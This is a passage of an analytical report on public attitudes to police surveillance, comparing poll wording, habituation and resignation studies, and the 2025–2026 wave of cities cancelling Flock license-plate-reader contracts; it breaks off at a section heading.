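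Hanwha's figure of 77.9 percent support for plate readers also includes people who supported them only under strict oversight and rules, a group that CivicScience and the institute did not count separately. This group made up nearly half of the supporters, and without it, support falls to 43.1 percent.

The sponsor seems to matter less when surveys cover similar details. In LVT's poll, 67 percent wanted data on unsuspicious plates deleted within 30 days. In the institute's survey, 53 percent wanted a limit of 30 days or less on data unconnected to a crime, and another 21 percent wanted police not to collect it at all. The institute even found more acceptance than Hanwha did of using plate readers in missing-child cases (88.3 percent against 80.8 percent).

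A sponsor can also choose which results to emphasize. Boucher concludes that the public accepts surveillance technology in public spaces and has "largely resolved" the question. But KSL's *Americans support targeted AI surveillance, oppose 'indiscriminate' monitoring* reports that 63 percent of respondents to the same poll worried that cameras with facial recognition could track them at a protest, town hall meeting or political rally. LVT's poll also found that 94 percent would expect nearby cameras to help solve a crime against them. This shows that people think cameras are useful to victims, but they may not want more of them.

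The institute recruited volunteers online for its survey and weighted their answers to match the population by age, sex and race or ethnicity, whereas Pew drew its 2019 sample at random. Volunteers may differ from other people in ways that weighting does not correct, so the institute's results are less precise than their decimals suggest.

### Opposing a technology and ending a programme

People who oppose a surveillance technology don't always want to get rid of it. Police1's *Survey*, a report on the institute's findings for a police audience, shows that only a third of respondents wanted to end existing programmes. Another 44.8 percent wanted to continue them with new restrictions, and 15.6 percent wanted to leave them as they were.

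About 60 percent would therefore keep existing programmes, even though 54 percent oppose plate readers in their community. At least 15 percent of the sample must hold both views, which is more than a quarter of the opponents.

One possible reason is status quo bias, a preference for an arrangement because it is already in place. A person might vote against buying cameras but see little point in removing them after the city has paid for them. The question also offered restrictions as a compromise, which let opponents object to how police use the cameras without demanding their removal. Police1's headline emphasized that six in ten favoured keeping the programmes, but a critic could use the same answers to say that nearly eight in ten wanted to restrict or end them.

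CivicScience got a different pattern by asking about proposals separately. Among people with an opinion, 43 percent supported cancelling contracts entirely over privacy concerns, although only 36 percent of all adults opposed plate readers. The figures differ partly because the first excludes undecided people. But the question about cancelling also gave a reason to do it, and respondents could support it without rejecting a compromise. The gap between the share of people who oppose a technology and the share who want to end it therefore depends partly on the alternatives a pollster offers.

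A councillor who reads that 54 percent oppose plate readers may expect most voters to back removal, but the institute's survey suggests many would settle for audits. Several cities nevertheless ended their contracts in 2026. None of these figures measures support for keeping a legal ban. After some years in force, a ban could also benefit from status quo bias.

### British polls and the choice of words

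British polls from 2019 contradict one another even more sharply. The Star's *Britons say they oppose police use of facial recognition tech* (2019) reported that almost two in three people in a poll commissioned by the Royal Society of Arts disagreed with police using artificial intelligence, such as facial recognition, to identify suspects. But a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, found that around 70 percent supported police use of facial recognition in criminal investigations. Nuffield Foundation's *British public want restrictions on the use of facial recognition technology* reported that 49 percent in the same survey supported its use in day-to-day policing if appropriate safeguards were in place.

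The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports a survey of 3,920 people in England and Wales in January 2025. Asked whether they would "support or oppose the use of facial recognition technology in policing", 64 percent supported it and 11 percent opposed it. This suggests a large rise in support since 2019 when compared with the Royal Society of Arts poll, but a small decline when compared with the Ada Lovelace figure of 70 percent.

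The word "AI" may itself lower support for police technology. The Police Foundation's *A safer city through technology?* (2026) found that 33 percent of Londoners supported police use of AI "generally", while 40 percent opposed it. Yet at least 60 percent backed almost every specific use they were asked about, and around eight in ten supported police adopting new technology.

British poll results vary less by sponsor than one might expect. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, independent researchers got results similar to the Home Office's. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets*, on a 2026 poll with the Daily Mail, found that 64 percent supported funding 40 new live facial recognition vans and 17 percent opposed it. The question described the vans as a way to identify wanted criminals, which probably increased support.

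The Home Office chose a flattering summary of its own survey. It said in a press release that 88 percent of people found it at least sometimes acceptable to use live facial recognition to locate suspects. That total includes 29 percent who answered "sometimes", and only 24 percent answered "always".

### Surveys that repeat a question

The best evidence of change comes from survey questions repeated over time. Two questions in the table, one about AI in general and one about consumer privacy, relate only indirectly to police surveillance.

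| Place | Question | Earlier | Later | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | Support live facial recognition to identify violent criminals | 84%, year to June 2025 | 77%, year to June 2026 | Less accepting |
| Scotland | Agree with police recognizing faces in public places to find wanted people | 66%, 2021 | 72%, 2025 | More accepting |
| UK | Net benefit score for police facial recognition | 1.23, 2022 | 1.17, 2024 | Slightly less accepting |
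| UK | Laws and regulation would make me more comfortable with AI | 62%, 2022 | 72%, 2024 | More demand for rules |
| United States | "Very" concerned about consumer privacy | 44%, 2022 | 51%, 2026 | More concerned |

The London figures come from a continuing survey of 19,200 residents (MOPAC, 2026) run by the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime, or MOPAC. Chance is very unlikely to produce a seven-point fall in a survey of that size. Support for identifying criminals rose from 80 percent in late 2022 to 84 percent in 2026, but the rise may reflect a change in wording, because the earlier figure refers to "serious" criminals and the later one to "violent" criminals.

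London is a good place to look for habituation because its police use live facial recognition and the technology has become more visible there. Enfield Dispatch's *Proper oversight needed for police using facial recognition technology* reports that a trial of cameras at some Underground stations began in February 2026. Londoners' support for the technology fell as the cameras arrived, the opposite of what the normalization thesis predicts, though it was still 77 percent.

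Distrust of the police could also lower support for surveillance. The Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC) found in 2022 that Londoners who didn't consider the Metropolitan Police trustworthy were about 25 percentage points less likely to support live facial recognition. A scandal that damaged trust could therefore reduce support even if nobody had changed their mind about the cameras.

In Scotland, by contrast, support for police use of biometrics rose among both men and women, according to surveys for the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, who oversees that use (Biometric Update, *Scottish public support the use of biometrics in policing, Commissioner survey says*). Scottish police authorities were still deciding whether to adopt live facial recognition, so local exposure to it cannot explain the rise. Scots might have got used to face recognition on their phones, or heard about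 its use by English police.

For the UK as a whole, the change in opinion between two surveys is too small to settle whether the public has become more accepting of surveillance. Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) surveyed over 4,000 adults in Britain in November 2022. Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) covered 3,513 people in late 2024. The researchers subtracted how concerning each person found a technology from how beneficial they found it, so a positive net benefit score means that perceived benefits outweigh concerns.

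A larger share of people in the second survey saw police facial recognition as beneficial (91 percent), and a larger share were concerned about it (39 percent). Concern rose slightly more than perceived benefit, so the net score fell. The researchers warn against treating the difference as conclusive, because the second survey added Northern Ireland and the surveys did not follow the same people over time.

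CivicScience's American figures show rising concern about consumer privacy. The company links the increase to data breaches at businesses, and the share of people who say a breach has exposed their data has reached 37 percent, the highest yet. Someone who worries about hackers stealing her bank details may still be happy for police to have cameras.

### How purpose changes the answer

Support for surveillance varies far more with its purpose than it varied over time in any of these surveys. In the National Policing Institute's survey, acceptance of plate readers ranged from 88.3 percent for finding missing or abducted children to 17.7 percent for monitoring protests. More than 80 percent accepted them for investigating violent crime and recovering stolen vehicles. By comparison, showing people accurate but one-sided messages about plate readers changed their policy preferences by less than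 five points.

Location has a similar effect in the Home Office survey. Live facial recognition at airports was acceptable to 81 percent of respondents, compared with 61 percent for shopping centres and high streets and 37 percent for residential streets. Its use in high-crime areas was always or usually acceptable to 79 percent, compared with 36 percent for low-crime areas.

Opposition in principle can also weaken when people are asked about specific crimes. 306 people told the Home Office that live facial recognition was never acceptable for locating suspects. When they were then shown a list of offences and asked which ones would make it acceptable, more than half chose murder, and only 30 percent still rejected it for every offence.

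These answers fit the exceptions that Madison and Vermont made to their bans for cases involving children. Police can expect much more public support for a narrow exception like these than for scanning everyone on the street. The results also suggest that a broad ban could lose public support one type of crime at a time, even if people become no more comfortable with general surveillance.

### Approval, resignation and the wish for rules

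Even a poll question repeated over time can mislead if it measures something other than approval. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found that researchers often use "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably, although the words mean different things. Polls on surveillance also tend not to distinguish between approval of a technology, resignation to it, belief that one is already being watched, and support for rules.

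Expecting to be watched can be mistaken for approving of it. In a 2022 survey, Pew asked people to choose between two statements, that people "should assume they are being monitored" in public and that they should have a right to privacy there. Sixty percent chose the first, but so did 46 percent of those who thought police facial recognition was a bad idea. At least 28 percent of the whole sample must have said both that people should assume they are monitored and that scanning them on the street is unacceptable.

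Resignation is harder to detect. When the Home Office asked whether live facial recognition would affect people's decision to enter an area, 67 percent said it would not. Some of them may welcome the cameras or not care about them, while others may dislike them but need to go there anyway. In the National Policing Institute's survey, 11.6 percent said concerns about plate readers had affected where they drove or whether they went somewhere in the past year. The other 88 percent may include people who were worried but had no other route to work.

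People can also hold views that seem to conflict. GB News' *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* reported on a poll of 2,000 British adults by Opinium for Face Int, a biometric security company. In the poll, 57 percent saw live facial recognition as a step towards a surveillance state, but 54 percent agreed that people who had committed no crime should not worry about police using it, so at least one in ten must have held both views. A poll that asked only about innocent people would have missed the concern about a surveillance state.

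Both supporters and opponents of surveillance widely favor rules. In the National Policing Institute's survey, 57.5 percent said they would support plate readers more if their police adopted the safeguards they had chosen. The most popular safeguard was independent audits. In the UK, the share who said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose by ten percentage points in two years. This rise counts against the idea that people stop caring about limits as a technology spreads, although the UK question covered AI in general.

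However, people can want rules without wanting a ban. Supporters of repeal in New Orleans proposed replacing the ban with safeguards, and a poll showing strong support for audits would have helped their case. Some people may also support a technology because they think the law already controls it. King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK*, a survey of over 2,000 adults carried out with the civil liberties group Liberty in June 2025, found significant gaps in public knowledge of how little regulation there was.

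### Are people who know the technology more accepting?

Research for the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, found in 2025 that people's comfort with facial recognition was linked to their experience of it on phones and at airports. This gives some support to the idea that familiarity makes people more accepting of surveillance. But those uses are mostly verification, which people choose for their own convenience, and people who already liked the technology may have been more willing to use it.

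Knowledge of police use seems to have a different effect. In Pew's 2022 survey, people who had heard a lot about police facial recognition were more likely to call it a bad idea than people who had heard little or nothing. Their opposition didn't necessarily come from doubt that the technology worked. In 2019, 40 percent of those who had heard a lot about facial recognition thought it very effective at identifying people, compared with 18 percent of those who had heard a little.

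Young people are also less accepting, although they have lived with digital surveillance for more of their lives. In 2019, 42 percent of Americans under 30 accepted police facial recognition for assessing threats in public, compared with 76 percent of those 65 and over. In 2026, 67.6 percent of Americans aged 25 to 34 opposed police plate readers, compared with 40.6 percent of those 65 and over. The Home Office also found more opposition among people aged 16 to 34. If young people keep these views as they age, the public will become less accepting as they replace older generations. But they may become more accepting with age, perhaps because older people tend to trust the police more.

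Few people in these surveys had much direct experience of police facial recognition. Only 422 of the Home Office's 3,920 respondents had seen or heard of their local police using it. Most knew the technology from the news or a description in the questionnaire, so their answers are weak evidence of how people react after years of walking past the cameras. To measure that, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after cameras were installed in their area, or run experiments that expose some people to monitoring and not others.

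## Does being monitored make people accept monitoring?

People who live under surveillance often stop reacting to it, but there is little evidence that they come to approve of it. In two studies that put sensors in people's homes for months, most participants got used to them, though some of these still objected. Surveys show only a weak and inconsistent link between how often people encounter facial recognition and how readily they accept it, and a survey taken once cannot show which causes which. Studies that question the same people before and after cameras arrive would be a better test, but they seem to be rare.

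### Four reasons to stop objecting

Suppose a commuter dislikes the face-matching cameras that police have installed at her station, but a year later she has stopped complaining. She may have become habituated to the cameras and no longer notice them, though her opinion of them might not have changed. Another possible reason is status quo bias, which may lead some opponents of license plate readers to keep existing programmes and could make her reluctant to remove the cameras.

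A commuter who cannot avoid a police camera may be resigned to it. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow call it "digital resignation" when people want to control what digital organisations know about them but feel unable to. They consider resignation a rational response and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. Their article proposes a theory and doesn't measure how common resignation is. It is also about companies, but the commuter has at least as much reason to feel powerless.

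Finally, she may have started out expecting the police to stop her by mistake, and worried less when they never did. This is the only one of the four explanations in which she has changed her mind about the risk. Her new view may still be wrong, because people can learn only from harms they find out about. Bob Briscoe, a researcher in communications systems, told CNN in 2017 that many harmless experiences of giving up privacy had made people complacent, although someone in power could later misuse the information.

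A poll could record the same answer in all four cases. The differences would appear if a newspaper revealed that officers were using the cameras to follow former partners, or if the city turned the cameras off for a year and then proposed to turn them back on.

| Reason for not objecting | If abuse comes to light | If the city switches the cameras off and later proposes them again |
|---|---|---|
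| Habituation | People notice the cameras again and react, at least for a while | Objections return, because the reaction recovers during the break |
| Status quo bias | People want the abuse corrected but the cameras kept | People oppose the cameras, because having none is now normal |
| Resignation | Few are surprised, and they protest only if they think it could work | Opposition is stronger than before, especially if protest ended the first programme |
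| Learning that the harm did not come | Support falls, because this is the harm people had stopped expecting | People support the cameras' return |

These predictions follow from the definitions, not from experiments. They matter for legal limits because only learning gives a voter a new reason to repeal a ban. A resigned voter may still favour a ban but do nothing to defend it. Draper said in an interview published by the University of Sydney that feeling powerless can discourage people from acting to protect their privacy, alone or together. If the residents who want a limit don't speak up, a council will hear mainly from the police.

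### Months of monitoring at home

*Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home* (Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues, 2012) reports on the Helsinki Privacy Experiment, which tested how people react to intense surveillance over a long period. The researchers put video cameras and microphones in ten households and logged the use of computers, phones, televisions and shop loyalty cards. The 12 participants filled in monthly questionnaires and gave interviews after six months and after a year.

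CNN reported that ten of the 12 said they had become accustomed to the lack of privacy. The researchers wrote that people can gradually get used to surveillance "even if they oppose it", which describes habituation or resignation better than approval.

All but one of the participants changed their behaviour to keep things from the system. Some gave up a favourite activity or hid it from the sensors, and others went to internet cafés because the logging of their searches bothered them as much as the cameras did. According to Aalto University's announcement, *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012), participants' concerns levelled off after about three months, and the researchers attributed this to the changes in behaviour. If so, people became calmer partly because the system was recording less of what they wanted to keep private. Passengers at a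 station with face-matching cameras have fewer ways to avoid being recorded, unless they travel another way.

The experiment doesn't support CNN's suggestion that privacy "may not be so valuable after all". The participants' concern levelled off but didn't disappear, and they had rearranged their lives to make the surveillance tolerable. Antti Oulasvirta, who led the study, said that these arrangements made the home "fragile", because any unexpected social event could disrupt them. One household left after six months because it found the loss of privacy unbearable. Counting only the people who stayed to the end would make surveillance look more tolerable than it was.

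The study also had only 12 participants, most of them in their twenties. Even if they had been a random sample, ten in 12 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 52 to 98 percent. But they were volunteers who answered an internet advertisement, so the sample left out people who would never let a researcher film them at home.

Roques, Vidal and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study in Montpellier between 2018 and 2022. Four pairs of students each spent an academic year in a flat with more than 70 sensors that recorded movement, energy use and contact with objects. In 48 interviews, the residents described how their reactions changed. At first they tried to look good for the researchers. One left parts of the flat unheated although she was cold, and another did housework he would otherwise have skipped.

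Keeping this up tired them out. They began to tell themselves that the data were unimportant or that collection was inevitable. "Our data are collected whatever we do," one resident said. Eventually some forgot about the sensors, and one described the cameras as part of the decor. In Montpellier, resignation seems to have come before habituation, so the two may be stages of one process.

The residents' worries faded less than their efforts to protect themselves. Throughout each year they kept mentioning the constant presence of the sensors, possible misuse of the data and the fear of being judged. Some of these worries persisted after the residents had stopped doing anything about them, so an observer who saw only their behaviour would have wrongly concluded that they no longer cared.

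Montpellier's residents gave up protecting themselves, while Helsinki's participants found routines they could tolerate. The setting may explain some of the difference. The Montpellier students paid no rent, which gave them a good reason to accept the sensors, and the researchers had rejected applicants who scored high on neuroticism, the people most likely to stay anxious.

In both cities, university researchers did the watching, and nobody risked arrest because of what the sensors recorded. The Helsinki team found that telling people who was watching and why made the surveillance seem less threatening. In Montpellier, a resident was reassured by the forms that researchers had to complete before they could see the data. Police cameras may not offer that kind of reassurance. The studies also measured stress, worry and behaviour, so they don't show how participants would have voted on a law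 to limit surveillance.

Street cameras are much easier to ignore than cameras in a bedroom. In *The Banality of Security*, Goold, Loader and Thumala quote a supermarket security manager who thought that people in London were filmed by 200 or 300 cameras a day and did not notice. He was guessing, but if he was right, many of them may never have had a reaction to the cameras that could weaken over time. They might object for the first time when they learn what the cameras can do, as people in New Orleans did in 2020.

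### Experience and acceptance in four countries

In August and September 2019, Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel surveyed 6,633 people in China, Germany, the UK and the US about facial recognition for *Between security and convenience* (2021). They recruited people through mobile apps and weighted the answers to resemble each country's internet users. Acceptance was highest in China and lowest in Germany. In *Facial Recognition* (2020), Steinacker, Meckel and colleagues used the same survey to examine the narrower question of whether people accepted the technology's use in public.

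| Country | Accept facial recognition in general | Accept its use in public | Surveillance cameras per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 67% | 50% | 14.4 |
| UK | 50% | 39% | 7.5 |
| US | 48% | 35% | 15.3 |
| Germany | 38% | 37% | 6.3 |

The first column leaves out the 8 percent of respondents who had never heard of the technology.

The survey gives the normalization thesis mixed support. China's government had adopted facial recognition most widely and Germany's least, which fits the thesis. But the US had slightly more surveillance cameras per head than China, and Americans were the least willing to accept facial recognition in public. The camera comparison is only a rough check, because most of those cameras did not recognize faces. The countries also differ in many other ways. In China, 61 percent of respondents said they trusted government institutions a lot, compared with 10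 percent in the UK and the US. Some Chinese respondents may also have been reluctant to criticize the state.

Comparing people within one country avoids some of these problems. Kostka and colleagues tested whether people with more experience of facial recognition were more accepting, after adjusting for age, income, education and other characteristics. The results were mixed:

- People who had seen the technology in many different settings were more accepting in Germany, but there was no clear link in the other three countries.
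- People who often used it privately were more accepting in China and the US.
- People who often encountered it in public were less accepting in Germany, and elsewhere there was again no clear link.

Frequent use was therefore associated with acceptance mainly where people had chosen to use the technology. Frequent exposure in public, the kind that a ban on police use is meant to prevent, was not associated with higher acceptance anywhere.

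Beliefs about the technology's benefits and risks were much more strongly linked to acceptance. In each country, people who thought facial recognition more reliable than other ways of identifying someone had roughly twice the odds of giving a more accepting answer. In Steinacker and colleagues' analysis of public use, people who saw the technology as a threat to their privacy had odds of greater acceptance about one-thirteenth as high as those who did not (e^−2.56, or 0.08).

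Experience may matter more than this analysis suggests. People who like a technology tend to call it reliable and safe, so the questions about beliefs and the question about acceptance may partly measure the same attitude. The analysis also held these beliefs constant when it estimated the effect of experience. If unlocking a phone by face every day persuades someone that the software works, and she accepts it for that reason, the analysis would attribute her acceptance entirely to that belief and not to her experience. It could therefore miss the effect of experience on people who learned from it that their fears were unfounded.

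Some of the acceptance in China may also be resignation. Biometric Update's *Study finds factors behind a society's acceptance of biometric surveillance* describes follow-up interviews in which people expressed helplessness and expected businesses and the government to take their data. One interviewee said the information had already leaked before facial recognition arrived. Someone who thinks this way can truthfully tell a pollster that she accepts the technology.

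### Why a correlation cannot show the cause

Even a strong link between familiarity and acceptance would not show that familiarity came first. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people whose opinions of facial recognition never change, half accept it and half don't. Of those who accept it, 80 percent unlock their phones by face, compared with 40 percent of the rest. That makes 600 users, of whom 400, or 67 percent, accept the technology. Of the 400 people who don't use it, 100, or 25 percent, accept it. A survey would find a gap of 42 percentage points, although using the technology had not changed anyone's mind.

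A third factor can also make people both familiar with a technology and willing to accept it. *Under big brother's watchful eye* (2022), a later article on the same four countries, found that people were more willing to accept facial recognition in public if they trusted government institutions or had an affinity for technology. Someone who likes technology probably also buys new devices sooner and uses more of their features. Researchers can adjust only for traits they have measured, which may not include all the ones that matter.

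Governments complicate the comparison further by choosing where to put cameras. A city can install more of them where residents object less. A city that bans facial recognition because its residents oppose it will have less of the technology and more opposition to it than other cities, even if exposure doesn't change anyone's opinion.

The bias can also make familiarity look as though it caused opposition, if people who are worried about facial recognition read more about it and notice it more often. This could explain why Germans who reported frequent exposure in public were less accepting. It could also help account for the finding in *Public perceptions about the police's use of facial recognition technologies* (2025) that familiarity was important in explaining both positive and negative expectations of police use.

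### The people who film and the people they film

Camera glasses look like ordinary glasses but can record whatever the wearer sees. For *Mind the Gap* (2026), Wang, Peng and colleagues surveyed 232 current or potential wearers and 293 bystanders in China about six situations, including a street, a hospital and a gym. On a seven-point scale, wearers' concern for the privacy of people around them averaged 4.59, while bystanders' concern for their own privacy averaged 5.07.

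Wearers who were more familiar with the glasses were less concerned, but bystanders' concern was about equally high at every level of familiarity. The two groups were therefore furthest apart where people knew the product best. If familiarity alone made people comfortable, it should have reduced concern in both groups. Wang and colleagues conclude that the groups disagree because of their different roles, and would still disagree if everyone knew more about the glasses.

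The data do not fully support that conclusion. The researchers surveyed people only once, and they recruited wearers partly from groups of smart-glasses enthusiasts. Wearers who felt uneasy about filming others may already have given up their glasses. Only about 13 of the bystanders had ever used such a device, and a bystander who knows a lot about the glasses has not necessarily been filmed by them. The survey therefore provides little evidence of how people react after strangers have recorded them many times.

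People who worry less about a technology don't necessarily support rules on it less. In the same study, familiarity made no detectable difference to how much information and protection bystanders wanted, or to how much wearers were willing to provide. Experienced wearers worried less, but they were about as willing as others to accept measures such as blurring faces or asking for consent.

beSpacific's *Ring and Nest helped normalize American surveillance* describes a similar result from an unscientific Washington Post survey of more than 50 owners of home security cameras. Most were fine with close surveillance as long as they were the ones watching.

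Police officers and shop owners with face-matching cameras are like the wearers, while most residents are bystanders. If experience reassures mainly the people who operate a system, officials could become comfortable with facial recognition while the public's view stayed the same. The New Orleans bar owner who grew more supportive of surveillance while hosting one of the cameras would fit this pattern.

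### What a stronger test would involve

A before-and-after survey would also need a comparison group in a similar place without cameras. Suppose support for a ban falls from 60 to 50 percent in a town that gets cameras, and from 60 to 54 percent in a town that does not. News coverage or a change in crime could explain the six-point fall that both towns share. The remaining four points would be the best estimate of the cameras' effect.

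Researchers would also have to track people who dropped out, since those who hated the cameras most might change their route or stop answering. To tell approval from resignation, researchers could ask people whether they would remove the cameras if it were up to them, and whether they thought objecting could make a difference. A resigned person would answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

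Few studies of this kind seem to exist. Roques and colleagues note that most research on the gap between people's privacy concerns and their behaviour uses data from a single point in time. Biały and colleagues reviewed studies of attitudes to AI, of which nearly 60 percent were surveys and 12.4 percent were survey experiments. Their review has no separate category for studies that follow the same people over time, though some of the surveys may have done so. A survey experiment can randomly assign people to read different descriptions of a camera system, but it can't reproduce the experience of living with one for a year.

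Cities often install cameras in stages, which gives researchers a natural comparison. London began its trial of live facial recognition at only some Underground stations, so researchers could compare passengers at those stations with passengers at others. It is too late to question the first group before their exposure began, but researchers can still do this at stations where the police have not yet installed cameras.

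## Can a surveillance technology already in wide use be pushed back?

Yes, although in the clearest recent case, license plate readers, only a small share of customers have cancelled. The Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm that is challenging the readers in court, lists 284 cancellations by American local governments between January 2025 and late October 2026. The leading supplier, Flock Safety, serves more than 5,000 communities. Most places that ended their contracts did not ban the cameras, so a later council or police chief could buy them again.

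License plate readers identify cars, so they are not biometric, and bans on facial recognition do not normally cover them. They are still the best current test of whether a surveillance technology can be pushed back once it becomes normal, because they were already common across much of the United States when the backlash against them began.

### What the cameras record and who can search it

A Flock camera photographs every car that passes. Software logs the car's plate, make, model, colour and details such as bumper stickers and scratches, then uploads the record to a nationwide database. Any police agency with a Flock contract can search that database, according to an ACLU post that Common Dreams quoted. Police can therefore follow a car through towns where they have no cameras.

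Flock told NPR that each customer has "sole authority" over sharing its data, and that the system records which agency ran each search and the reason it gave. But NPR's report (Michigan Public, 2026) found that many city officials had shared more data than they realized, and that federal agencies including the Border Patrol had searched it. Bridgewater, a small town in Virginia, cancelled its contract after journalists revealed that police across the country had searched its data millions of times.

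AI has also made the footage more useful. In TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026), Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology says police can search Flock's cameras for keywords and people. He adds that the Border Patrol uses AI to look for suspicious driving patterns in plate data and then stops the drivers. Another Flock product, Nova, has raised concerns because it connects plate data to people's personal information, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

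The cameras are densest around Atlanta, Flock's home city. Smalley (2026) noted in *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* that the metropolitan area reportedly has about 5,000 plate readers.

### How many places have ended their contracts?

Two groups keep the main national counts, and both oppose the way police use the cameras. One is Secure Justice, the nonprofit suing San Francisco over its facial recognition ban. Its *Flock Termination Tracker* covers terminations, suspensions and decisions not to renew. By the end of August 2026, the group had counted 214 cities and counties since 2021. Ninety of them acted in August, four times as many as in July.

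The Institute for Justice's total is higher because it is more recent, even though its list starts in 2025 and leaves out places that paused their cameras or switched suppliers. Each entry links to a source, so readers can check it.

The list slightly overstates how many places have stopped using plate readers. It counts Newport, Kentucky, twice, and the city of Newburgh, New York, in both September and October. It also includes Milwaukee County for removing cameras from its parks, and Richmond, Virginia, whose contract runs until July 2027. But the list ends on October 22, so it misses later decisions, such as the 5 to 2 vote in November by the council of Columbia, Missouri, not to renew its contract (Matos, 2026, *Columbia City Council votes not to renew contract with Flock Safety*).

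Cancellations seem to have slowed in October. The institute counts at least 85 in September, close to Secure Justice's figure for August, but only 30 in the first three weeks of October. That is a drop from about three a day to fewer than one and a half, although some October decisions may have been added to the list late.

Even if every entry were a separate Flock customer, 284 cancellations would be between 5 and 6 percent of the communities Flock serves. Company spokesperson Courtney Terlecki said in August that new city partnerships had outnumbered nonrenewals by about 10 to 1 in 2026.

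That ratio is hard to check because Flock did not say how many customers it had added. Secure Justice counted 165 cancellations in the first eight months of the year. Ten times that would be 1,650 new cities, or about a third of all the communities Flock serves. The company may have grown that fast, or its count of "nonrenewals" may leave out contracts that cities ended early, which make up most of the institute's list. Terlecki also spoke before September's cancellations.

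### State orders and city votes

The best-known decisions differ in how firmly they bind anyone.

| Place | Decision in 2026 | How the cameras could stay or return |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Transport department barred all plate readers from state highways | The department changes its policy |
| Texas | Governor stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras | The governor lifts the order, or cities pay for their own |
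| Los Angeles | Police declined to renew their Flock contract | The Police Commission approves a new contract after public input |
| San Diego, California | Council ended the police contract, 7–0 | The city signs a new contract |
| New Bedford, Massachusetts | Council banned city use over the mayor's veto, 8–3 | The council repeals the ban |
| Providence, Rhode Island | Council voted for a ban, 9–3 | The mayor vetoes it and the council fails to override him |

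Florida's order of August 31 applies to every manufacturer's cameras but only on state highways. A few days earlier, Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, had said that where people drive is "none of the government's damn business". Several sheriffs then stopped using Flock's cameras on any road. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott, also a Republican, acted on August 28, just before the Texas Tribune revealed that a state agency had secretly taken $30 million from a tax on car insurance to pay for Flock cameras. El Paso's council then voted unanimously to shut down the city's 150 cameras and require council approval for any new ones.

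The Los Angeles police said in July that they would not renew their contract with Flock because it gave the company ownership of the data. This is the least settled of the six decisions, because Smalley reported in September that the department was still negotiating with Flock.

San Diego's council reversed its support for license plate readers within a year. In December 2025 it approved their continued use by 5 votes to 3, after hundreds of residents came to speak, most of them against (KPBS (2025)). A majority voted again in June 2026 to continue the Flock contract. On November 16 the council voted unanimously to end it. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a KPBS story reposted by a local advocacy group, called the reversal stunning. The city must remove the cameras by February 1, 2027, according to Ludy's *San Diego begins process to remove Flock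 license plate cameras* (2026).

New Bedford went further and passed a ban. Its mayor, Jon Mitchell, objected that the council was "throwing the baby out with the bathwater". The ban had little immediate effect because the contract had already expired and the cameras had been off since August, Focal News reported in *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras* (2026). The ban will matter if the police want plate readers again.

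Providence still has its cameras, although the council gave final approval to an ordinance banning them on December 3. Mayor Brett Smiley promised to veto it. Focal News' *Providence City Council Bans Flock Cameras* (2026) reports that he credited the cameras with helping to find a stabbing suspect within hours and to investigate cases of missing children and fatal hit-and-runs. Supporters of the ban need ten votes to override him, one more than they had. As of December 7 he had not issued the veto, according to News Radio 920's *Mayor Promises Veto Of Council Ban Of Automated Reading Cameras* (2026).

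### What set off the revolt

The pushback began with fear of immigration enforcement. In August 2025, an Illinois audit found that Flock had broken state law by letting Customs and Border Protection search Illinois license plate data. Two months later, California's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon for sharing data with federal agencies. A 2026 City of Berkeley memo lists both cases. Mountain View, California, ended its contract in February 2026 after its police chief disclosed that unauthorized agencies had searched the city's data for more than a year (San José Spotlight).

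That month the doorbell company Ring also cancelled a partnership with Flock, after a backlash against Ring's Super Bowl advertisement about finding lost dogs. The advertisement did not feature Flock's technology, but several cities then suspended or ended their contracts with Flock, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock*.

Officers' misuse of the system gave people with no interest in immigration a reason to object. The Institute for Justice had counted more than 140 examples by August 2026, including wrongful stops and officers who stalked people they were attracted to (*Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse*, 2026). Prosecutors in Lufkin, Texas, charged one officer with 100 felonies over misuse of Flock data.

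Flock's search records may help explain why so many cases came to light. A plate search leaves an entry that an auditor, a reporter or a suspicious colleague can find, whereas officers who ask someone else by email to run a face search often leave no record of it in the case file.

Errors also contributed to the pushback. A city inspector general's audit alleged that in two months, Los Angeles police had investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen. Cumberland, Rhode Island, voted 6 to 1 to end its contract after a lawsuit over a false arrest.

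Some officials stopped trusting Flock. In late October 2025, Cambridge, Massachusetts, removed 16 of the company's cameras. A month later, Flock's technicians installed two more without the city's knowledge, under a work order that should have been cancelled (City of Cambridge (2025)). Officials in Maries County, Missouri, ended their contract after Flock's representatives missed a meeting.

The governors cannot have caused most of the August surge, since they acted in its last four days, but they did contribute to later cancellations. Four Florida counties ended their contracts in September after the state revoked permits for cameras on its roads, and Hewitt, Texas, cited the loss of state funding.

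Some cancellations led to others. Five neighbouring police agencies in Wisconsin quit together after learning that their data had gone out of state. Richmond's mayor said that the system had become "less useful" now that other local governments had left it. Because a shared network can lose value as members leave, the 284 decisions were not all independent judgments about surveillance.

Not all of them were about privacy, either. Itasca County, Minnesota, called its cameras "easy money to cut", and Salida, Colorado, said its cameras had produced too few results. In St. Louis County, Minnesota, the sheriff decided not to renew after someone stole half of the county's cameras.

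### Why both parties joined

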